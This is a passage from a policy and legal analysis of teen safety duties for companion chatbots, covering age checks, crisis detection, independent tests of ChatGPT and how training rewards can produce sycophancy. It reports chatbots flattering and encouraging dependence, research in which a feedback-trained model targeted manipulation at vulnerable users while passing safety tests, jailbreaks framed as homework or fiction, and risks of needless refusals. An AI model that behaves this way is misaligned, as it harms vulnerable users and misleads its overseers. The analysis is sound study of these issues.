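Chatbot plaintiffs have fewer studies to rely on than social media plaintiffs, but saved conversations may give them better evidence about the individual child. The weak research could still hurt them before trial, since judges can exclude expert testimony that lacks a reliable scientific basis. Testimony that companion chatbots cause depression in teenagers would be much easier to exclude than testimony that a particular reply was dangerous for a suicidal child.

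### From a population to one child

Even excellent research on teenagers in general would not settle a particular family's case. In an invented example, 100,000 teenagers use a companion chatbot for a year and 14 die by suicide, when ten would have died without it. A regulator would have good reason to act on the four additional deaths. But they are only 29% of the 14, so a family could not show from these figures alone that their child had probably died because of the chatbot.

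An average effect of zero would not prove that nobody was harmed. If a chatbot caused five deaths and prevented five others, the number of deaths would not change, and a study of the whole group would find no effect. Both effects are possible. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Like the case reports, the survey had no comparison group, so it is no stronger as evidence of benefit than they are as evidence of harm. If a chatbot did encourage one teenager to die, the fact that it helped another would not excuse the company.

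A family therefore has to rely mainly on evidence about its own child, including the order of events. Symptoms that began before the child used a chatbot, as OpenAI says Adam Raine's did, weaken the family's case. Symptoms that began soon afterwards, as Megan Garcia alleged of her son's, help its case less than they might seem to, because mental disorders most commonly begin at about 14 and a half, according to Nagata and colleagues. Many teenagers who become ill soon after downloading an app would therefore have become ill anyway.

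## Which safeguards would providers have to add, and do they work?

In independent tests in autumn 2026, ChatGPT refused sexual role-play with teenagers but often missed a crisis and failed to recognise children who had registered as adults. Lawsuits, settlements and statutes call for safeguards against these and other problems. Adam Raine's parents, for instance, asked the court to order age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide, and quarterly independent audits.

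The table shows where the main demands come from. It leaves out Adam's Law and other statutes whose main duties have not taken effect. A dash means that no source in that column clearly calls for the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Lawsuits over chatbots | Orders and settlements involving Meta | California and New York laws in force | UK rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | *Raine* | New Mexico order; states' settlement | Design code, unless all users get children's protections | Implied by the planned ban on sexual role-play |
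| Protective defaults for teenagers | — | States' settlement | Design code | Children's Code |
| Crisis response | *Raine* | — | SB 243; New York | — |
| Break reminders | — | States' settlement | SB 243 | Planned |
| Parental tools | *Raine* | States' settlement | — | — |
| Disclosure that the chatbot is AI | — | — | SB 243; New York | — |
| Limits on sexual or romantic role-play | *Garcia* (settled) | New Mexico order | SB 243, for some sexual content | Planned, for sexual content |
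| Limits on data | Kentucky; Florida | — | Design code, mostly blocked | Children's Code |
| Independent audits | *Raine* | States' settlement | — | — |

### How a company can tell who is a child

Many of these safeguards apply only to teenagers, so they depend on age assurance. The cheapest method is *self-declaration*, which means asking users for their date of birth. It collects little data but works only if children tell the truth.

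*Behavioural prediction* is meant to find the others. A company typically trains a classifier on accounts whose owners' ages it knows, then uses it to estimate how likely another account is to belong to a minor. OpenAI began rolling this out in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the software uses how long the account has existed, when the person is active, how they use ChatGPT and what age they gave. It may also use the general topics they discuss, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

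*Face estimation* uses a model trained on photographs of people of known ages to estimate someone's age without identifying them. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six of these systems. On one large set of photographs, the average error was about three years. An error of this size matters most for people close to 18. If the errors followed a bell curve around the true age, a system that admitted everyone who looked 18 or older would admit about 30% of 16-year-olds. Requiring people to look at least 25 would cut this to under 1%, but about nine in ten 20-year-olds would then have to prove their age some other way.

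*Document checks* are usually the most accurate method for people who have photo ID. Persona, the company that verifies ages for OpenAI, compares the ID with a selfie, which makes it harder for a teenager to use an older sibling's licence. OpenAI uses Persona mainly for adults whom its software has mistaken for teenagers. Some of those adults consider the check an invasion of privacy, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

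Even a fairly accurate system makes a lot of mistakes on a popular service. The figures in this table are invented.

| Group | Number of users |
|---|---|
| All users | 100 million |
| Minors (10% of users) | 10 million |
| Minors the system misses (it catches 90%) | 1 million |
| Adults | 90 million |
| Adults the system wrongly restricts (5%) | 4.5 million |

A third of the 13.5 million accounts in teen mode, or 4.5 million, would belong to adults. The company could lower the threshold for treating someone as a minor. That might catch 97% of minors, missing only 300,000, but also restrict 15% of adults, or 13.5 million people.

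The 90% figure could also overstate how well the software works. If 6 million of the minors had given their real age, the software only had to find the other 4 million, and it would have found 3 million of them, or 75%. A regulator should therefore ask how well a system detects children who lied about their age.

OpenAI's system at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s who reportedly used ChatGPT each week.

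Testers at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute could not get ChatGPT to treat their accounts as children's (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). Over a week, they sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. When they eventually wrote that they were 13, ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts stayed in adult mode.

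OpenAI told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that it deliberately waits for several signals and may need two weeks to predict a user's age. Until then, it applies some extra protections, though weaker ones than in teen mode. One statement is poor evidence of age, since an adult might type "I am 13" while writing a story, but a child in crisis could say a great deal in two weeks. Because SB 243's duties to minors depend on what the provider knows, a family could argue that OpenAI knew a user's age once ChatGPT had acknowledged it. No court appears to have decided this.

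### Detecting a crisis

Crisis-detection software scores a message or a longer part of a conversation for risk. If the score passes a threshold, the app can show a hotline, block a reply or send the conversation to a human reviewer. The threshold determines which mistakes the software makes. Suppose, in another invented example, that 1,000 of a million teenage users reveal a suicidal crisis in one week.

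| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Crises detected | 950 | 700 |
| Crises missed | 50 | 300 |
| False alarms | 29,970 | 1,998 |
| Reviewers needed, at 300 cases a week each | About 103 | About 9 |

A low threshold makes sense for showing a hotline number, because a teenager who doesn't need it can ignore it. But alerting parents could put a teenager with an abusive parent at risk, and fear of an alert might stop others from confiding in anybody. A company can set a higher threshold for alerting parents than for showing the number.

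Safeguards may also weaken over a long conversation, as OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025. A language model continues the text it is given, so weeks of affectionate role-play make another affectionate reply more likely and an abrupt referral to a hotline less likely. The model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, so early warning signs may fall outside what it reads.

Long conversations also give the software more chances to fail. If each reply independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, a teenager who received 1,000 replies would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one dangerous one.

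A filter can also catch a message without ending a harmful conversation. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test on Character.AI in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old. The app filtered one message during a sexual exchange, but the character continued and suggested moving to a private chat.

### What the tests of ChatGPT found

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. It is a set of prompts, filters and settings rather than a separate model, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute, which gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, had been testing teenagers' accounts that summer and ran the same test prompts again after the launch.

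ChatGPT became more likely to suggest talking to a trusted adult. But when the institute's clinical reviewers thought a crisis resource was necessary, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Fowler reports that referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional also fell, from 68% to 58%. On an apparently broader measure, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals it should have made.

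OpenAI replied that its own, larger dataset showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the same period. Both accounts could be true, because the total would rise if more teenagers used ChatGPT or discussed these subjects, even if ChatGPT missed a larger share of serious cases. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to publish the share of crises in which ChatGPT showed a hotline.

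Telling a teenager to talk to an adult may be good advice, but it probably does not satisfy SB 243's referral requirement. However, the institute's prompts covered several mental health conditions, so not every response that omitted a hotline would break the law.

In October, the Center for Countering Digital Harm, formerly the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested whether ChatGPT would give harmful information to a child. Its researchers asked 30 questions from each of four accounts registered to 13-year-olds, starting a new conversation every time. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful (41%). They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71, often claiming that the question was for homework or fiction, and obtained another 49 harmful answers, bringing the total to 98 out of 120 (82%). One reply was a "final goodbye" letter, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's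 Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

The institute, by contrast, found that ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for suicide or self-harm. Different questions and definitions probably explain much of the difference, since the center counted some answers that included crisis resources as harmful. A jury would learn more from reading the replies than from comparing the percentages. OpenAI objected that the center's method was not consistent across AI products, which is a good reason not to rank ChatGPT against its rivals on this evidence but does not make the replies safer.

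### Whether alerts reach parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls*. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can block ChatGPT at certain hours and turn off its memory, but cannot read the conversations. Software looks for signs that the teenager may be in danger, and trained reviewers decide whether to alert the parent. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* that it was adding alerts about eating disorders.

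The institute's testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, in some cases for an hour, without triggering an alert. They received four alerts on other accounts, all of which already had weeks of sensitive conversations. The institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that much of the testing took place before the accounts finished linking, which can take several hours.

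The center's test helps resolve this disagreement because its researchers waited at least a day after linking the accounts. The British and Irish parent accounts received alerts within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, so an account does not need weeks of history to trigger an alert. The American and Canadian parent accounts had received nothing five days after the test ended, so slow linking cannot explain every failure. Four accounts are too few to estimate how often alerts arrive. Outsiders can't tell whether the software missed the danger or a reviewer decided against an alert, but an independent auditor with access to OpenAI's records could find out.

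OpenAI promised alerts only "in limited high-risk situations". A state that calls this promise deceptive would have to show that a reasonable parent expected more. Oregon may have to make that argument. According to Newsroom America, it sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company endangered children and misled parents about ChatGPT's safety.

Even alerts that worked perfectly would miss many teenagers, because they require a parent to link the accounts and the teenager to keep using the linked one. Some controls are also easier to get around than a parent might assume. During Study Hours, ChatGPT is supposed to guide rather than answer, but a teenager can leave this mode by deleting a short prefix from the prompt. OpenAI told Fried that this flexibility was intentional.

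### Breaks, disclosure and role-play

Companies can easily add break reminders, which need only a timer. The best evidence on whether reminders work comes from social media. Internal TikTok documents, which NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported on in 2024, showed that a 60-minute limit with a prompt reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Users could continue by entering a passcode. A reminder every three hours, which a teenager can dismiss, will probably do even less.

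A block that only a parent can lift should be more effective, but Meta (2026) exempts direct messages from its new night block and daily limit so that teenagers can reach friends and family. It is unclear from the announcement whether a conversation with an AI character counts as a direct message. If it does, neither will apply to the part of the app most like a companion chatbot.

Limits on sexual role-play have performed better, at least in ChatGPT. Software can often recognise a sexual scene from a single reply, but emotional dependence can develop over hundreds of replies that look harmless. OpenAI's rules for users under 18 prohibit ChatGPT from using romantic language or encouraging dependence, but the institute found no improvement in conversations about friendship. When a tester wrote that her other friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop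 talking to me."

A notice that the chatbot is AI would not have helped in that conversation, because the tester already knew she was talking to one. Disclosure can prevent deception, but people can still become attached to something they know is software.

### Taking companions away from teenagers

Character.AI and Meta have gone further by blocking teenagers from using the product. On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by November 25 (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*, 2025). It started with a two-hour daily limit and planned to reduce this to zero. It planned to identify minors with its own age-detection tool and outside services such as Persona (Çelebi, *Character.AI is closing the door on under-18 users*, 2025).

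Child safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the planned age checks. No independent test appears to have measured how many minors still get through. The 2.1 million accounts registered to minors in the bankruptcy data are not a measure of this, since they include children who gave their real age and may have lost access. Bot Mutiny reports that the states told the bankruptcy court that any sale must address age checks.

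Meta first planned to let parents decide whether teenagers could use its AI characters. In October 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) announced that parents would be able to block some or all of the characters and see which topics their children discussed. Teenagers could already use only a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education and sport. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version. The suspension also covers people who say they are adults but whom Meta's software identifies as likely teenagers.

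Checking that characters are gone is easier than checking that they are safe, because a tester only has to see whether a teenager's account can open one. But teenagers can still use Meta's general AI assistant, and some may confide in it instead. Meta called the suspension temporary and gave no date for the characters' return.

### The costs

Age assurance requires companies to collect more information about all users, including adults. Persona, which checks ages for OpenAI, deletes selfies and IDs within seven days, and OpenAI says it receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. These limits reduce the risk of a data leak but don't eliminate it. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained ID photographs of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled users' appeals about their age.

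Crisis detection also creates sensitive records, such as the risk scores in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to examine the sale. The states had warned that the proposed terms would not require a buyer to honour deletion requests, according to Giella. A law that requires crisis detection should therefore limit how long companies keep the results and how they use them.

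Bans also take chatbots away from teenagers who benefit from them. The evidence of benefit is weak, but so is much of the evidence of harm. Teenagers with no supportive adult at home may lose more than others. Character.AI gave its users less than four weeks' notice of its ban, which is a short time for anyone who had come to depend on a character, even with a gradual reduction in hours.

Finally, teenagers may move to less careful services, as Meta has argued about social media. Some evidence of such movement comes from American laws requiring pornographic websites to check ages. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (David Lang and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest noncompliant site rose by 48%. The data did not separate children from adults.

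A ban can still reduce harm even if some teenagers move to other apps. If 40% of them moved to another app and the rest stopped using companions, the new app would have to be more than 2.5 times as dangerous as the old one for total harm to rise. This is possible, since companion apps have done badly in tests with crisis messages. SB 243 reduces the problem by covering companies of every size, but California would find it much harder to enforce the law against a small app run from abroad.

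## Would these duties change how models are trained?

These duties will probably change how models are trained, but less than they change the software around the models. No American or British rule in force in early December 2026 appears to specify which replies a company should reward when it trains a chatbot, and a provider can meet most current duties with filters, timers and age checks. Lawsuits put more pressure on training, because a family can argue that a company made its chatbot dangerous by rewarding the wrong replies. How companies respond will depend largely on whether retraining a model costs more than keeping teenagers away from it.

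### Five choices and the law on each

A company can make a chatbot safer by changing the training data, the reward used in training, the written policy on how the chatbot should behave, the tests before release, or the layers outside the model.

| Choice | Claims and rules that bear on it | How directly |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Privacy claims by Kentucky and Florida; UK GDPR | Directly for children's messages, but hardly at all for the chatbot's manner |
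| Reward | Defective design, negligence, unfair practices | Indirectly, through the threat of damages and penalties |
| Written behaviour policy | Defective design and negligence; deception, if the company publishes a policy and ignores it | Fairly directly, because a jury can read the policy |
| Tests before release | Negligence, failure to warn, UK impact assessments | Fairly directly, because a company should know what reasonable tests would have shown |
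| Layers outside the model | SB 243, the New Mexico order against Meta, planned UK rules | Directly, often by naming the feature |

The claims about training data mostly concern consent. Kentucky accuses Character.AI of failing to disclose that it trained its model on children's data, according to MLex's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit over chatbot safety (US)*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action in October 2026 over OpenAI's collection of children's data. Such claims can affect the model as well as the data. In 2022, WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled with the FTC over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent, and had to destroy any algorithms it had built from that data. But a chatbot retrained without children's messages could be just as flattering,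 since adults also like agreement.

A *behaviour policy*, such as OpenAI's Model Spec for ChatGPT, changes a chatbot only if staff use it to write training examples, instruct raters or grade replies, or put parts of it in the system prompt. California's design code apparently requires companies to enforce their own published policies, and a state might argue that these include documents like the Model Spec.

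The *reward* is the hardest part of training to regulate directly. The California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 came closest to doing so, with its clause on validating a child's beliefs. Vermont's design code, which takes effect in January 2027, might also cover it. In a December 2025 letter to 13 AI companies, attorneys general noted that the Vermont law imposes a specific duty of care towards children (Iowa Attorney General, 2025).

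### How a reward can teach flattery

Companies usually combine several weighted signals into one reward. A simple reward with two signals is R = Q + w × A, where Q measures how well a reply serves the user, A measures how likely the user is to approve of it, and w is the weight on approval.

Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that nobody at school talks to her and that it is her only friend. The scores in this table are invented.

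| Candidate reply | Serves her interests (Q) | Likely approval (A) | Total if w = 0.5 | Total if w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You don't need them. You have me." | 4 | 9 | 8.5 | 17.5 |
| "I'm glad you told me. Who could you sit with tomorrow?" | 8 | 5 | 10.5 | 15.5 |

The second reply wins when the weight is below 1, and the first wins when it is above 1. A company could end up isolating lonely teenagers without anyone deciding to, because someone raised the weight when customers seemed to like the results.

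Training makes the higher-scoring reply more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Developers commonly penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. With the usual penalty, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring reply over the other by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their totals and β is the strength of the penalty. If the two replies were equally likely at first and β is 2, a lead of two points produces odds of about 2.7 to 1. Out of every 100 times the model gave one of these replies, the number in which it told the girl that she doesn't need other people would rise from 27 at the lower weight to 73 at the higher one.

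A reward for longer conversations can have the same effect without measuring approval. If the girl takes the advice to find someone to sit with, she may close the app and text a classmate. That would be good for her, but the company's software would record that the reply ended the conversation.

### Two companies that rewarded what users liked

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of reward at the companion app Chai. The researchers trained a reward model on old conversations. In its simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it, so the last reply before a user left always counted as a failure. The chatbot then drafted several replies to each new message, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

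In randomised tests on the app's users, this method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. The researchers also tracked ratings and how often users asked for a different reply. None of these metrics measures whether people were better off. The chatbot was a small model by today's standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current products. However, the method needs only ordinary usage records.

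Chai's reward model selected among finished replies and never changed the chatbot's weights, so a court order that only prohibited training a chatbot to prolong conversations would not have covered this method. Small providers that rent a model don't control its post-training, but they could still influence how flattering the chatbot is by selecting among its replies in the same way.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is better evidence about a modern assistant. The company finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Combined with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".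 The invented example above shows the same effect with one weight.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It later said this was "the wrong call" and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

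The withdrawal also shows that a company can make some fixes quickly. OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night to reduce the harm, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous model. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would also refine its "core training techniques", which takes longer.

Florida and the Raines both cite OpenAI's admission about GPT-4o's flattery, but Adam died on April 11, two weeks before the faulty update came out. His parents would need evidence that the version he used had a similar problem. OpenAI has acknowledged discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update, so internal records from that period may matter more to their case than the update.

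### What experiments add

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already received safety training, and at first it behaved well in almost all the conversations. In simulated therapy, some users wanted support for a harmful plan, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that supported it. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging these users' plans.

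The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users easy to exploit in this way. The model learned to recognise them from background details, such as signs of depending too much on their chatbot therapist, and treated everyone else normally. Testers could easily miss this harm, because a model that gave harmful advice only to the 20 vulnerable people among 1,000 typical users would pass 98% of the checks.

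Two attempts to prevent this had limited success. Adding safety examples during training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes left subtler manipulation. A company that relied on either method could get reassuring test results for a chatbot that was still dangerous.

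Language models simulated the users in this experiment, and the background details made vulnerable users easier to spot than a real teenager might be. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it does not measure how often commercial training does so.

A company can also make a model sycophantic without rewarding approval. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on these examples and asked them factual and medical questions.

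| Change in the user's message | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None, averaged across all the question sets | 7.4 |
| The user expressed sadness | 11.9 |
| The user stated a false belief | 11 |

Training two of the models on cold replies did not have this effect, which suggests that warmth, rather than the extra training, was responsible. The warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals, so an ordinary safety test would not have found the problem. A system prompt asking for warmth also increased errors, though less consistently.

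The test questions were mostly quiz questions with right answers, and comforting a lonely teenager is a different task. The result still matters to companion providers because they sell chatbots designed to be warm, and their users are often sad. It also weakens the defence that a friendly persona is only a matter of style.

Neither experiment tested how flattery affects people. The 2026 review by Nagata and colleagues describes an experiment that did, but only over a single conversation. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned teenagers to chatbots trained with different rewards and then followed them. That experiment would be the most useful to a court, but running it on children at risk would probably be unethical.

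### What plaintiffs allege about OpenAI's training

In their *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025, the Raines go beyond missing safeguards and allege that OpenAI deliberately changed ChatGPT's rules on self-harm to keep people talking. Their lawyers say this changes the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages (Ostrovsky, 2025, *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*).

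| Date | Rule, as the complaint and Ostrovsky describe it |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for inappropriate content, including content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | Let users feel heard and offer crisis resources, but do not "change or quit the conversation"; do not encourage or enable self-harm |
| February 2025 | Self-harm is missing from the list of disallowed content and appears in a section on taking extra care; the ban on encouraging or enabling it remains |

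The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, argues that an instruction to continue the conversation conflicts with an instruction not to enable self-harm. That is a good argument when a user keeps asking for methods. But a chatbot could follow both instructions with someone who only says he wants to die. It could listen, refuse to give any information about methods, and urge him to contact a person he trusts.

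In their complaint, the Raines also interpret the 2022 rule broadly, saying it required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide. The text they quote covers content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, which does not clearly include a teenager's statement that he feels hopeless. Returning to that rule might not have been safer for Adam in every conversation, although it should have stopped ChatGPT from discussing methods.

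According to the complaint, Adam's use rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025. His parents attribute the increase to the new rules. Worsening depression might also have led him to use ChatGPT more, even if the chatbot had not changed, so his parents would need to show when OpenAI trained his version on each rule and how its replies changed.

Their allegations about testing are easier to check. The Raines say that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week so that it could release GPT-4o a day before a Google event. They also compare two results from OpenAI's later safety report on GPT-5, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers sent a single message but 73.5% in conversations with several messages. The two tests may have used different questions, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap.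 Even so, a company that expects long conversations has little excuse for not testing its model on them.

Other plaintiffs make similar claims about OpenAI's motives. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), Allan Brooks, a Canadian adult, attributes his harm to "deliberate design choices". Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states that sued in October 2026 share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The complaints treat sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as attempts to build dependence. According to ArcaMax, Florida alleges that ChatGPT agrees with users because longer conversations produce more data and make purchases more likely.

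No public evidence shows that OpenAI directly rewarded ChatGPT for longer conversations. But OpenAI has said it looks at "usage patterns" when it tests a new version on a small group of users, which could favour a more engaging model even if training does not reward time spent. The financial motive is also mixed, because a subscriber who pays a flat fee costs more to serve the longer she talks but is less likely to cancel if she feels she needs the chatbot.

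OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and says the family quoted his conversations selectively. In its court filing, it said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says it keeps improving ChatGPT's training to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. In August 2025, it said GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and better at avoiding emotional reliance (Fortune, 2025). Altman wrote that October that ChatGPT should act like a friend only if the user wants it to, "not because we are usage-maxxing".

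### Behaviour policies for under-18s

Companies have changed their rules for teenagers several times since the lawsuits began:

- **Character.AI** announced a separate model for under-18s in December 2024, about two months after Garcia sued. It was meant to be more cautious, especially about romance. Less than a year later, the company decided to end open-ended chats for under-18s altogether.
- **Meta** removed passages from its internal rules that had allowed romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them in August 2025. It then said that it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers and to direct them to expert help.
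- **OpenAI** added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec in December 2025. They put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals, such as giving users as much freedom as possible, and tell ChatGPT to encourage support from people offline.

The timing suggests that lawsuits and bad publicity can change companies' written policies, but it does not prove that either caused the changes. A policy can also fail in practice, as OpenAI's rule against encouraging dependence did in the autumn 2026 tests.

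### Why the law might change training anyway

To learn how a company chose its training reward, plaintiffs can use discovery to ask for the weight on each signal, the results of each trial version and messages from employees who objected. OpenAI published its own account of the April 2025 update, including the testers' doubts. A company that knows a jury may read such doubts has a stronger reason to take them seriously, or at least to record why it went ahead.

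A different reward might also count as a reasonable alternative design. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o within about a day, so it could hardly argue that it was unable to offer a less sycophantic version. In other cases, a family's expert might need to build the alternative. Retraining a large commercial model would be expensive and would require the company's cooperation, but a method like Chai's might approximate the result for less money. The expert could have the original model write several replies to each of the teenager's messages, use a safer reward model to select among them, and compare the selected replies with the chatbot's actual ones.

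Filters are also poorly suited to preventing dependence, because it builds up over many replies that each look harmless. If dependence becomes important in these cases, companies will find it harder to rely only on safeguards outside the model.

State officials have begun to ask about training explicitly. In the December 2025 letter, the attorneys general blamed sycophancy partly on training from human feedback and cited OpenAI's own explanation of the thumbs-up signal. Besides tests before release and independent audits, they asked companies to:

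- train the people who rate replies to recognise sycophantic and delusional ones
- recall a product if the company cannot stop such replies
- keep decisions about safety separate from "revenue optimization"
- publish the specific changes to training data and fine-tuning that follow a problem

A state could turn these requests into terms of a settlement, but it could not easily obtain all of them from a judge.

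OpenAI has already changed how it trains its models to handle sensitive conversations. In October 2025, it reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory replies in these conversations by 65% to 80%. It also said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. The figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations, and the company might have made the improvements even without the lawsuits. But the results show that better training is feasible, and plaintiffs can use that against a competitor that has not tried it.

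### Why companies may change something else

Excluding teenagers may be a provider's cheapest response to these duties. Suppose a provider earns $100 million a year, 4% of it from teenagers, and expects that retraining its model to be less flattering would drive away 6% of its customers. Excluding teenagers would cost $4 million in lost revenue, while retraining would cost $6 million plus the cost of the work. If teenagers brought in 10% of revenue, retraining would probably be cheaper. A general assistant that students use for homework therefore has more reason to retrain than a romantic companion app whose customers are nearly all adults.

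This calculation assumes that age checks keep teenagers out. If the checks miss one teenager in eight, those teenagers still talk to the unchanged model, and the company could still face their claims. That risk gives even an adults-only provider some reason to make its model safer for everyone.

Companies also object that one model serves many kinds of users. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Altman has said that tighter safety restrictions made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. A company that makes its chatbot less warm to protect a few teenagers may lose adults who value that warmth.

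But the same model can behave differently with different users. The company could mark some training conversations as involving a minor, reward different replies in those conversations, and add the same mark to the system prompt for teenagers' accounts. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to treat users differently based on much subtler cues. This approach fails when the company mistakes a teenager for an adult, so the model's default behavior with users of unknown age also matters.

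Judges will struggle to specify the reward used to train a chatbot. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that Kentucky wants a permanent injunction against Character.AI over a design that the state says elicits emotional attachment. An order not to elicit attachment would be too vague for an engineer to follow. A judge could instead set the reward's weight on approval at 0.5, but that number would become meaningless as soon as the company changed how it measured approval. Orders that dictate what a chatbot says also raise the greatest First Amendment problems. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the Raines mostly asked for measures outside the model.

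A judge could more easily order a company to test for dependence and let an auditor see the results. The auditor would have to change the test regularly and include simulated users who are already vulnerable, because a company might otherwise train its model to pass a familiar test without fixing the behaviour.

The threat of damages deters a company less if it could not pay them. Suppose a safer training reward costs $500,000 and would remove a 10% chance of a $10 million judgment. A rich company saves $1 million on average, so the change is worthwhile. A start-up with $2 million in assets can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $200,000 and it has no financial reason to make the change. Character.AI's bankruptcy suggests this concern is realistic. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer that had to pay the full judgment would charge more for a dangerous design.

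### Side effects

Liability could make chatbots refuse too much. In the example of the lonely girl, a company that scored replies only for avoiding risk might prefer a third reply, "I can't talk about this." The company could easily defend that message in isolation, but a teenager who has just confided in someone for the first time might take it as a rejection and tell nobody else. Companies should therefore measure unhelpful refusals as well as dangerous replies, and courts should count needless refusals against a design when comparing it with alternatives.

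Companies might also do less internal research. Meta's own studies of young users became evidence against it, so a cautious lawyer could advise a chatbot company not to study dependence. This would only partly protect the company, which can still be negligent if it should have known of a danger or failed to run an obvious test. But punitive damages usually depend on what the company actually knew, so avoiding research could still save it money. A legal duty to test and report would remove much of that advantage, since the company would have to explain a missing study.

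Laws to slow down testing could have a similar effect if legislators write them carelessly. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that Arkansas wants OpenAI to pause its testing of advanced models. That demand seems to be about autonomous agents, but a version broad enough to stop tests with simulated teenagers would make companion chatbots less safe.

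### When one company trains the model and another deploys it

The company that offers a chatbot to the public is the obvious defendant, but it may not have caused the chatbot's flattery. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let the claims against Google continue partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component. Courts have not settled how to divide responsibility when a provider rents a general model from another company and adds its own persona.

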